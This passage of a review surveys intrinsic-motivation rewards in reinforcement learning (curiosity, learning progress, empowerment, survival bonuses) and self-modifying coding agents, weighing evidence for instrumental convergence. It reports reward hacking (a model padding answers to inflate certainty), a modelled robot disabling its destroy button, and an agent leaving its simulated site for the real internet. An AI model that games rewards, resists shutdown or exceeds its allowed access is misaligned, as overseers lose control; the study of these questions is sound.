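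Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on maths problems in this way. Its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a model trained with correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while that of the model trained with correct answers fell to 8.5%.

Gaining information often makes a model more certain, but a model rewarded for certainty can also become more certain without learning anything new. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to measure certainty, the model in training learned to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answers. This raised its certainty score, but its accuracy collapsed. They avoided the problem by measuring certainty with the current version of the model instead.

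That solution can fail with longer training. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained three small models with Intuitor for longer, and accuracy in all three rose at first and then declined. In two of them, certainty kept rising while accuracy on a set of maths problems fell to zero. Their method ranks the tokens in each response by certainty and compares responses at several points in the ranking. It rewards only responses that beat at least three-quarters of the others. One model trained this way finished with an average of 39.2% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor at its best.

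Rewarding unlikely responses and rewarding certainty can therefore both improve reasoning, at least for a while. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Dai and colleagues also rewarded correct answers. But if rewarding certainty can also help, a gain from a curiosity bonus is weak evidence that most tasks require seeking novelty. The bonus may instead correct a fault in a particular training method.

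### Comparing curiosity with an instrumental search

The best evidence that curiosity resembles an instrumental search for information comes from agents that trained on curiosity alone before receiving a task. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent this way on one Doom map, then had it look for a vest on another map with different wall textures. It learned faster and earned more reward than a curious agent that started from scratch on the second map. The pretrained agent had learned something useful for a goal it didn't yet have, although both maps mainly required it to walk along corridors and through rooms.

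However, the agent may not keep what it has learned. Another agent in the same paper was trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. On the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 98 after more training there with curiosity alone. It could not get past a difficult point, and once everything before that point had become familiar, it received almost no reward and its skills deteriorated. An agent that valued those skills as a means to a later goal would have had a reason to keep them.

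Curious agents also did poorly when a discovery required long preparation. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six locked doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two of the doors, so to reach it the player must leave two of the easier doors closed, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues report that their agent rarely did this, because the novelty bonus gave it too little reason to save the keys. Their method handled the immediate consequences of decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans.

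An agent that seeks information as a means to a goal should stop when more information would no longer help, but when a curiosity bonus drives the search, the designer often has to end it. When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus for unlikely responses at full strength throughout training, the average score was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The average rose to 50.6% when they kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it abruptly.

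## Experiments with rewards for learning progress and reaching goals

Pathak's Mario-playing agent lost some of its skills once it had nothing new to see. Rewards for competence depend instead on what an agent can do. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a state that an agent has visited often. A reward for knowledge makes that state uninteresting, but a reward for competence can still make it worth visiting if the agent is getting faster at reaching it.

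Some competence rewards are given when the agent reaches a goal it has set itself, and others when it gets better at reaching that goal. Many systems use both, choosing what the agent practises by how fast it is improving and then rewarding it for succeeding.

### How to measure progress

If a robot's reward is its earlier prediction error minus its recent one, it can earn reward by turning from a leaf in the wind to a white wall. If its average error is 0.80 for the leaf and 0.05 for the wall, it gets 0.75. Practising gripping a ball and reducing its error from 0.40 to 0.35 would earn it only 0.05. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) explains that a robot with this reward would focus on switching between activities rather than on the activities themselves.

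Oudeyer and Kaplan give two formulas that avoid this. In the first, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the robot predicts an event, observes it, updates its predictor and then predicts the same event again:

reward = error before the update − error after the update.

This works only if the robot learns slowly. A robot that always predicts that a coin will land the way it last did is wrong half the time. After each flip, its updated prediction matches the result, so its error falls from 1 to 0 on half of all flips. It earns an average reward of 0.5 per flip without learning anything.

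The second formula groups similar situations into regions and tracks the errors in each region R separately:

reward = ⟨E_R(t − θ)⟩ − ⟨E_R(t)⟩,

where E_R is the prediction error in that region, the angle brackets mean an average over several predictions, and θ is how far back the comparison goes. The leaf and the wall now belong to different regions, so the robot earns 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 for watching one and 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 for watching the other.

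Competence progress works in the same way, but measures how far the robot ends up from a goal g instead of how wrong its prediction was. If D(g) is that distance, then

reward = D(g) at an earlier attempt − D(g) now.

A robot that misses a target by 10 cm on its first attempt and by 2 cm on its last earns a total reward of 8, however many attempts it makes, because the distances in between cancel out. It can't keep earning this reward on a goal it has mastered.

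One alternative is to have the agent practise goals of medium difficulty, but these don't always leave it more to learn. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the video game Minecraft, where players can get jungle planks only if they start in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect player succeeds only 20% of the time.

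Progress is also hard to measure accurately. If a robot always has a 50% chance of success and we compare two batches of 20 attempts, its success rate will typically appear to change by about 0.16 through luck alone. Larger batches reduce this error but are slower to show real changes.

### Choosing between three goals

Suppose a robot can practise pushing a cube, stacking two cubes or opening a locked drawer. We measure its success rate on each goal over two periods.

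| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stacking | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Opening the drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot divides its practice in proportion to progress, it will spend all of it on stacking. Most systems also choose some goals at random, because otherwise the robot would never find out that it could now open the drawer. If it chooses at random 30% of the time, it will spend 80% of its practice on stacking and 10% on each of the other two goals.

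A robot that valued improvement only as a means would first determine which of these goals its task requires. If the task is to push cubes off a table, practising stacking helps only if it also improves pushing. To get something out of the drawer, the robot should look for a key.

Practising stacking makes more sense if the robot doesn't yet know its task. If each of the three goals is equally likely to be needed, raising its success rate at stacking to 0.95 would increase its average chance of success from 0.47 to 0.63. Rewarding progress is therefore a reasonable substitute for rewarding preparation for an unknown task, provided that the goals on the list are about equally likely to be needed.

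### Four senses of competence

*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) shows that "competence" can refer to several things. It takes four senses of the word that an earlier study found in writings on self-determination theory, Deci and Ryan's theory of motivation, and matches each with rewards from reinforcement learning.

| Sense | What the agent observes | Example of a matching reward |
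|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Its action has changed something | The size of the change, with less reward for familiar results |
| Skill use | It has a chance to use a skill, or is using one | How easy it is to tell which skill the agent is using |
| Task performance | It is doing well at a task it intended to do | Closeness to a goal it has set itself |
| Capacity growth | Its skills are getting stronger or more numerous | Learning progress |

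Capacity growth is the closest of these to self-improvement. Someone who enjoys flicking a light switch has effectance without getting better at anything. Rewards for task performance can even discourage improvement. If the robot in the example chose its own goals and got a reward only for succeeding, it would keep pushing the cube, while a reward for choosing the goal it was worst at would make it keep trying the locked drawer.

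The senses also overlap. Lintunen and colleagues find that learning progress fits capacity growth, task performance at a suitable level of difficulty, and finding opportunities to use a skill. An agent can also acquire skills without a reward for having more of them. In an early system by Barto and colleagues, the agent began learning a new skill the first time it observed each important event, such as a light turning on. Its reward depended on how surprising it was to reach the event, so it gained skills as a by-product.

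### Robots that practise where they improve

Oudeyer and colleagues called their method Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot starts with a single region containing all its experiences and splits any region that collects too many. Each region has its own predictor and a record of that predictor's errors. Before acting, the robot considers several possible actions and usually chooses the one whose region has recently shown the most learning progress.

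The first experiment simulated a two-wheeled robot that tried to predict its distance from a toy. The robot's sounds made the toy move at random, stop, or jump to the robot, depending on their frequency. The robot concentrated first on making the toy jump, since the distance was then always close to zero and easy to predict. After learning this, it moved on to stopping the toy, where the distance depended on how it set its wheels. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move unpredictably.

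The researchers ran this simulation 100 times and measured how well the robot learned to predict its distance from the stopped toy. It learned about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. The random robot was ahead at first, because a third of its actions stopped the toy while the other robot was still learning the easy case.

They then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. The robot could turn its head, bite and swing a leg, and it could detect whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. It started with no information about how these actions and detections were related. In one run, it first looked around, then bit and swung at nothing in particular, and later learned to bite the toy it could bite and hit the toy it could hit, though none of these actions had its own reward.

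Each run with the real robot took hours, so the researchers trained a model of its surroundings and simulated 200 more runs. In all of them, the simulated robot had a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and in 78% it had a period of repeatedly hitting the right toy. In 34%, it followed the full expected order, from looking around to aimless actions and then successful ones.

These robots chose each action only for the progress they expected from it, and the toys returned to rest before the next one. The experiments therefore don't show whether a robot would spend a long time on something unrewarding to make later learning easier. Omohundro's chess robot does this when it gives up playing time to install a better search algorithm.

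### Choosing goals and avoiding forgetting

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) used learning progress only to decide what an agent should practise. The agent, a simulated robot arm, could practise reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing it somewhere or stacking it on another cube. In a tenth of its episodes, it tested itself to estimate its success at each kind of goal. It practised mostly the kinds on which its success was changing fastest, whether up or down. While practising, it received a reward of 0 when it met the goal and −1 when it didn't, so the part of the system that controlled the arm was not rewarded for improving.

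The researchers added up to seven kinds of goal that involved cubes the arm could never reach. With four achievable kinds and seven impossible ones, an agent that chooses at random spends 64% of its practice on impossible goals. The advantage of choosing goals by learning progress grew as the researchers added more impossible kinds.

They also tested what happened when a skill stopped working. After the agent had learned four kinds of goal, they shifted its perception of one cube, so that it began to fail at pushing that cube. The agent that chose goals by learning progress recovered 95% of its earlier overall performance in an average of 43,000 episodes over 10 trials, while an agent that chose goals at random needed 78,000.

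The agent recovered faster because the method gives a goal more practice when its success rate changes, even if the change is a fall. This makes sense for choosing goals, but the same measure would be a strange reward for an agent that planned ahead, because the agent could keep earning it by forgetting and relearning. If success at pushing fell from 0.95 to 0.70 and then returned to 0.95, the agent would earn 0.50 with no net improvement. If the reward subtracted losses from gains, the agent would earn nothing overall for this.

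### A curriculum in Minecraft

Kanitscheider and colleagues tested learning progress on a much larger set of goals. They asked an agent to obtain one of 107 Minecraft items, from dirt to diamond tools, and gave it a reward if it succeeded within five minutes of game time. Many items require others first; for example, an agent has to make suitable tools before it can mine diamonds.

The study compared several ways of training the agent and counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts.

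| How the agent trained | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Random requests, no bonus | 17 |
| Random requests, bonus for collecting any item on the list | 43 |
| Random requests, bonus only for items it could not yet reliably obtain | About 70 |
| The same bonus, requests chosen by gains or losses in success | 82 |
| The same bonus, requests chosen by gains only | 79 |

The bonus for collecting any item could distract the agent, because it often earned more from easy items than from attempting the difficult one it had been asked for. Removing the bonus for items it could already obtain in 10% of attempts helped. Choosing requests by learning progress added only about 12 more items, so most of the improvement came from the exploration bonuses.

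When the curriculum counted only gains, the agent repeatedly forgot and relearned how to obtain many items. If it got better at finding saplings, for example, the curriculum selected saplings as a goal more often. The agent then spent more time on the surface, got better at finding other surface items and forgot how to mine. Counting losses as well prevented these cycles, because the curriculum selected underground items again as soon as the agent got worse at obtaining them.

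Each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, and the researchers report only one run per method, though they say results varied little between runs. The difference between 17 and 82 items is large enough to be meaningful, unlike the difference between 79 and 82. The researchers set a low threshold for counting an item as learned because they cared more about raising success on a new item from almost nothing to 5% than about making a familiar skill more reliable. That could be the wrong choice for an agent that needed one particular item.

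### A language model that predicts its own progress

An agent can't measure its progress on each goal separately if there are too many goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model with 248 million parameters in a text world called Little-Zoo. Its 25,000 goals included picking up objects, growing plants with water, feeding plants to herbivores and feeding herbivores to carnivores. Of these goals, 80% were impossible because something necessary, such as water, was missing, and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing carnivores. Over 500,000 episodes, an agent that chose goals evenly would attempt each one only about 20 times.

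MAGELLAN estimates progress as follows:

1. A copy of the language model reads a goal, and a small network attached to it predicts the agent's chance of success.
2. Both learn from the results of the agent's recent attempts. Similar goals have similar internal representations, so a result on one also changes the predictions for others.
3. The system keeps older versions of this predictor and compares their predictions with the current one. The size of the difference is the estimated progress.
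4. The agent practises goals in proportion to their estimated progress, with some random choices. It receives a reward only when it achieves the goal.

Across eight random seeds, MAGELLAN was the only method that reached 90% success in every category without human help in grouping the goals. A method that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. However, a simpler method learned faster when experts had sorted the goals into categories and put all the impossible ones in a single group.

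MAGELLAN could also predict how likely the agent was to succeed at goals it had never practised. Its average error was 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the method with expert groups and 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately, which predicted failure on every new goal.

Among these methods, MAGELLAN comes closest to the self-knowledge that Omohundro thought self-improvement would require. But it predicts only how often the agent will succeed, and doesn't model why the agent fails or how a different design might do better. Gaven and colleagues also judge the agent by its average success over all goals, weighted equally, so learning to grow another kind of plant raises the average by the same amount whether or not anyone needs that plant.

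### Systems that rewrite their own code

In all these experiments, the agent improves by practising, but its designers decide how it learns. The robot arm can get better at stacking, but it can't replace its learning algorithm or change the formula that measures its progress, whereas Omohundro's self-improving system could.

In 2003, Schmidhuber described a system of this kind, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of its code once it had proved that the change would increase its expected utility. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible for a complicated system. For example, a new testing tool might help a programming agent, or it might cause the agent's language model to make more mistakes.

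Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They began with a simple programming agent that used an existing language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could run commands and edit files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high benchmark scores and few working descendants.
2. A language model examined records of that agent's attempts at the benchmark and proposed a new feature.
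3. The agent added the feature to its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted programming tasks, and the system added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and choosing the best of several attempts at a problem. The changes also helped when the researchers switched to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%.

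The Darwin Gödel Machine gives no reward for improvement itself. Suppose one agent scores 50%, the same as its parent, and another scores 30%, up from its parent's 20%. If both have the same number of descendants, the system is more likely to choose the first, whereas a reward for progress would favour the second. Self-improvement is therefore closer to an instrumental goal here than in the experiments with robots and games, because a change to the code matters for its effect on programming ability.

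Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that self-improvement was useful. In one comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, so better programming ability in later agents couldn't help produce further improvements. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. This supports the first half of Bostrom's thesis for programming tasks. Programming is an unusually favourable case, though, because the benchmark tests the same skill that is needed to modify the agent, whereas a chess program could become much stronger without getting better at rewriting itself.

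The experiment gives little evidence that agents will seek self-improvement on their own. The agents modified themselves because the researchers' system prompted them to, and they could not change how that system selected agents or retrain the language model.

Other self-modifying systems differ in some of these features. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent and its descendants, together called a clade, are. This is closer to valuing an agent's capacity for improvement than to valuing its current score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. They come closer to the redesign that Omohundro described than an agent that only chooses what to practise does.

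## Experiments with rewards for control

In most early experiments with empowerment, the agent does not learn. The researcher gives it an exact model of its world, which it uses to calculate how much empowerment it would have after each possible action. It then chooses the action that gives it the most. If such an agent avoids danger or collects objects, the cause must be the empowerment measure, because no learning algorithm is involved.

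### Mazes, boxes and pendulums

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used a maze of 10 by 10 cells in 2005. Salge and colleagues report that an agent looking five steps ahead had between 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment, which means it could reach 11 cells from the worst position and about 46 from the best. Cells with higher empowerment also tended to have a shorter average distance to the other cells in the maze, including those more than five steps away. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore tend to move towards central places, which is a sensible way to prepare for having to reach an unknown cell.

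In a second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an open grid. If the agent could push and see the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. If the agent could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was the same everywhere. A box that the agent couldn't push lowered empowerment nearby, because it was only an obstacle.

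This looks only a little like an interest in resources. The agent is drawn to something it can use, but it only needs to be near the box, and it would value an empty box as much as a full one.

Tobias Jung and colleagues later applied empowerment to problems of balance. In one, a motor controls a hanging pendulum but is too weak to lift it in a single swing. A controller that seeks empowerment swings the pendulum back and forth until it stands upright, then keeps it there, though nobody has specified that position as a goal. The same kind of controller can ride a simulated bicycle. Upright positions offer many options because a small push in either direction soon leads to very different movements.

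The result depends on the strength of the motor. When Salge and colleagues allowed the controller more power, it sometimes left the pendulum hanging at the bottom. A strong motor can move the pendulum from there to all the relevant positions, so balancing it is unnecessary.

### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes agents in a world of blocks, similar to Minecraft, that could pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. Before each move, for each of its twelve possible actions, the agent simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted how many different locations they led to.

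Three kinds of agent each spent 1,000 turns in identical worlds. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent cleared a shaft through the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks it removed. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of any hole it dug.

In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. The agent usually took a block from a safe distance away, placed it over the lava and crossed. It did this without planning to build a bridge, because holding a block gave it more options than not holding one, and putting the block over the lava gave it more still.

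In the last world, lava spread across the ground. Some agents built a small island and stood on it, some dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and others stopped the lava with dams and trenches. No agent died in about 50 trials. The researchers had set no penalty for dying, but death reduces empowerment to zero.

These agents kept their options open and protected themselves, but the evidence that they gathered resources is weak. They could carry only one block, so they could not build up a stock. The flying agent destroyed blocks that an agent with other goals might have wanted later. It counted only the locations it could reach, so blocks mattered only if they helped or hindered movement.

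Self-protection should carry over to larger worlds if the agent can predict what will disable it. The agents in these experiments knew exactly how lava would spread. An agent that had to learn this from experience might walk into the first lava it met. It might also be too cautious. An agent that doesn't know what its actions will do in a new place calculates that it has little control there, so it would avoid the place even if exploring it would increase its empowerment in the long run.

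### Agents with no reason to move

Because an agent with high empowerment has little reason to explore, it can end up idle in several situations:

- **At a local peak.** In a maze, an agent that looks only at its next move stops wherever every neighbouring cell has less empowerment, even if there is a much better place a few steps further on.
- **With too much power.** If the agent in the 10-by-10 maze looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach all 100 cells from anywhere. Its empowerment is about 6.6 bits in every cell, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".
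- **After finishing its work.** In one typical run in the block world, the climbing agent's empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which it mostly stayed at the top of its staircase.
- **In a refuge.** Some of the agents that escaped the lava stood on an island one block wide and did nothing.

The pendulum often escapes the first problem because its momentum carries it through positions with less empowerment. In the block world, the random sampling helped because it gave two about equally good actions slightly different scores each time, which was enough to keep the agent moving.

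An agent that has stopped acquiring control may still defend the control it has. The agent on its island did nothing, but it also avoided every step into the lava, and it would presumably resist anything else that took away its options.

### Estimating empowerment in larger problems

With twelve actions and 15 steps, there are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, so the block-world agents sampled only 1,000. Sampling works well when most outcomes are easy to reach. Suppose an agent can reach ten locations. If random sequences lead to each of them equally often, 50 samples will find nearly all ten. If 91% of sequences lead to one location and 1% to each of the others, 50 samples will find only four or five on average. The agent would estimate its empowerment at about 2.2 bits, when the true figure is 3.3.

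This error can be useful, since an option that depends on one precise sequence of actions is easy to lose. But this sampling method requires a deterministic environment and an exact model of it.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced counting with a guessing game:

1. The agent chooses a sequence of actions at random and carries it out.
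2. A neural network called the decoder sees the situation before and after, and guesses which sequence the agent chose.
3. The decoder learns from its mistakes, while the agent learns to choose sequences that the decoder can tell apart.

If A is the sequence of actions and q is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct one, the estimate is

H(A) + average of log₂ q.

Suppose the agent chooses each of four actions with equal probability, so H(A) is 2 bits. If the decoder always gives the correct action a probability of 1, the estimate is 2 bits. If the decoder can only narrow the choice to two actions, q is 1/2 and the estimate is 1 bit.

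On average, the estimate cannot exceed the true value for the agent's way of choosing actions, but it can be far lower. A decoder trained on little data from a place will make poor predictions there, so an agent that seeks high estimates may prefer familiar places simply because the decoder is more accurate in them.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Skill-discovery methods apply the same game to whole patterns of behaviour. The best-known is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*. At the start of each episode, the method gives the agent a random skill number z. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out the number from the states that the agent visits. At each step, the agent receives

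log₂ q(z | state) − log₂ p(z),

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number and p is the chance of drawing that number. With 50 skills, p is 0.02. The agent gets nothing if the discriminator is only guessing, and 5.6 bits per step if it is certain.

Simulated robots trained in this way learned to walk and jump without any reward for either. On several standard tasks, one of the learned skills happened to solve the task. The robots had therefore acquired abilities that were useful for goals they didn't have, as an agent preparing for an unknown task would.

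DIAYN's reward is closely related to empowerment, because it measures how much information the choice of skill gives about the states that follow. However, empowerment measures what the agent could do from a position, while DIAYN rewards what the agent does, so a robot must carry out its skills to earn the reward, even if it is standing somewhere with many options.

This also affects whether the agent avoids death. Suppose an episode ends when the robot falls over, and the discriminator is 50% sure of the correct skill. The first term of the reward is then −1 bit. With that term alone, the robot would lose reward at every step and would do best to fall over immediately. The second term adds 5.6 bits, so the total is 4.6 bits and the robot gains by staying upright. The second term is the same for every skill and state, so it doesn't depend on how much control the robot has. The robot protects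 itself because its designers added a constant to the reward, which tells us little about whether agents that want control will generally want to survive.

### Influence over other agents

Salge and colleagues describe simulations by Philippe Capdepuy in which several agents each sought their own empowerment. In some worlds, one agent could gain only if another lost, while in others all of them reached high empowerment. When the agents could sense only how crowded their surroundings were, they formed clusters, since an agent alone in empty space sensed the same thing whatever it did. But an agent in a dense crowd couldn't move.

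Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents directly for affecting what others did. After acting, an agent uses a model of its neighbour to predict how the neighbour would have responded to each of the other actions the agent could have taken. The agent's reward is the difference between the neighbour's probable behaviour given the action the agent took and the neighbour's average behaviour over all the actions the agent could have taken.

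Suppose an agent moves half the time and stands still the other half. If its neighbour goes left 90% of the time when the agent moves and 10% of the time when the agent stands still, the agent earns an average of 0.53 bits per step. If the neighbour ignores the agent, the agent earns nothing.

The researchers tested this in two games in which agents collect apples but do badly as a group if each is too selfish. Groups with the influence reward collected more apples than groups without it. In one game, an influential agent learned to move only when going after apples, so its neighbours could use its movement as a signal that apples were nearby.

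Here the agent gained influence by being informative, since its neighbours had no reason to respond to a useless signal. But the formula would give the same reward for influence gained by blocking a corridor or making threats. The agents also received a reward for apples, which limited how much they could gain by obstructing one another. It is therefore unclear whether influence would remain cooperative if agents could coerce each other with little loss to themselves.

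### Rewarding a machine for a person's power

Several researchers have turned the idea around and rewarded a machine for increasing a person's control instead of its own.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. They reasoned that typing something predictable gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

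To create training examples, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to calculate how likely the text after each cut was. They kept the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold and trained the assistant to suggest that continuation. With a threshold of 80%, for instance, the assistant learns to finish a line if the rest is obvious, but to leave the choice of algorithm to the programmer.

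In tests with a language model playing the programmer, the method had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative for one assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also ran a study with 18 people, using a much lower threshold of about 6%. In that study, 78% of participants said they would prefer the new assistant to an untrained one that suggested up to 20 tokens at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the new assistant.

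This is only loosely an experiment with empowerment, because the assistant never receives a reward for the programmer's control. It learns to imitate text that another model finds predictable, and predictability gives only a rough upper limit on how much control the programmer would have exercised by typing that text. The assistant also has no way to gather resources or protect itself, but Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would create a general power-seeking agent.

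Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a more ambitious reward. Their robot doesn't try to find out what people want. For each person, it considers a wide range of possible goals g and calculates

power = log₂ Σ (chance of achieving g)².

Squaring the probability of each outcome favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

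The robot combines people's power by adding up 2^(−power) for everyone, and it tries to keep the total low. If two people have 1 bit of power each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot removes one person's last choice, that person has 0 bits and their term becomes 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains.

Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the world. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It acquired the key as a means of increasing the person's control, because the person would have more options with the door open.

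Heitzig and Potham (2026) give a clearer case of self-protection in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. Under most of the assumptions they try, the robot disables the destroy button because, although the button gives the person an extra option, using it would permanently take away the robot's help. The robot usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects the person to use the buttons too often or considers its own help too valuable to interrupt.

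The robot's reward contains no term for its own survival or power, so self-preservation is an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. This result is a calculation about a simple model, and nobody has trained a robot to do it. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the world being small. The more useful a robot is, the more power people lose without it, so a more capable robot would have a stronger reason to stop them from destroying it and, if it were capable enough, from pausing it.

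The robot might also gain power as a side effect. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and shares everything it finds. If people can't understand some of the results, only the robot can use them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot's gain may not matter as long as people's power is also growing.

### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used empowerment to evaluate agents, not to reward them. They recorded language models playing text games, browsing websites and using software tools. They then trained neural networks to estimate how much knowing an agent's latest action, in addition to its current situation, improves predictions of its future situation.

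Unlike Klyubin's measure, their *effective empowerment* depends on the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that always did the same thing in a given situation would score zero on it, however many options it had.

Agents with higher effective empowerment were often better at their tasks. On a set of simulated websites, empowerment and task performance were closely related in three of the four areas tested, although the researchers compared only four models. The relationship disappeared in the fourth area, online shopping, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

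The exceptions resemble the problems with rewards for control. The model Qwen2.5-32B often left the simulated version of Reddit for the real internet, which gave it high empowerment even though it was failing its tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smaller ones scored higher because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. An agent trained to increase this measure could learn either behavior.

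Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site. An agent now had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, managed to log in on 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment was 0.15 bits when it typed a valid password and −0.11 when it typed an invalid one. (The estimate can be negative because it is approximate.)

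The agent got no reward for control or for logging in, so it sought access only because its tasks required it. That makes this a better example of an instrumental goal than any agent rewarded for empowerment. The example is still limited, because the researchers designed the site so that no task was possible without the password. Song and colleagues suggest using the measure to detect when an agent gains more access than its designers intended.

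## Experiments with homeostatic and survival rewards

Agents that sought empowerment protected themselves from lava because a dead agent has no control. Designers can also reward survival more directly by giving the agent a bonus for every step it stays alive, penalising it for dying, or rewarding it for keeping internal variables such as energy near a healthy level. All three methods discourage an agent from starving, but their effects differ when the agent can finish its task, take a risk or tamper with the sensors that measure these variables.

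### Bonuses for staying alive and penalties for death

Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 0.01 for every step it keeps running, and its discount factor is 0.99. If it never stops, the discounted bonuses add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Suppose it can also complete a task that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Running forever and completing the task are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With a bonus of 0.02 per step, running forever is worth 2, and the agent should avoid completing the task even when it is one step away.

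An agent that valued survival only as a chance to complete the task later would never hesitate to complete it now, because it discounts later rewards.

A penalty for death avoids this conflict, provided that completing the task doesn't count as dying. The penalty and the survival bonus differ only when something other than death, such as success, can end the episode. If only death can end it, they are equivalent, because a bonus of 0.01 per step over T steps adds up to 1 − 0.99^T, which is a constant minus the discounted value of a penalty of 1 at step T.

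However, a penalty for dying can make an agent too cautious. Suppose an agent has one chance at a task worth 1 and will die in the attempt with probability p. If it values survival only as a means to this task, it should try however high the risk, because surviving without trying achieves nothing. With a penalty of 1, the attempt is worth (1 − p) − p, so the agent should refuse if p is above 50%. With a penalty of 10, it should refuse if p is above about 9%.

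A designer can also create or remove a preference for survival by accident. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) considers an idealised agent that knows its environment and gets a reward of zero at every step after death. If its rewards while alive lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from each of those rewards makes death the best possible outcome, so the agent kills itself whenever it can.

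Some task rewards already contain a survival bonus. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated body that receives 1 minus its effort at each step. When the researchers trained it for survival alone, it used more muscle effort than under the original reward, and its estimated chance of surviving was 0.68 instead of 0.69. The constant 1 in the original reward had already provided about as much incentive to survive as this training method could use.

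### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived Hull's idea of a drive in mathematical form. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of numbers, such as its glucose level and body temperature. The *set point* is the ideal value of each number, and the *drive*, D, is the distance between the internal state and the set point. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

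reward = D before − D after.

For example, suppose an animal is short of 3 units of food and 4 units of water. If its drive is the straight-line distance from the set point, the drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Eating 3 units of food reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. If the animal had been hungry but not thirsty, the same meal would have reduced its drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. Once the animal has had enough food and water, eating another 3 units of food raises its drive from 0 to 3, for a reward of −3.

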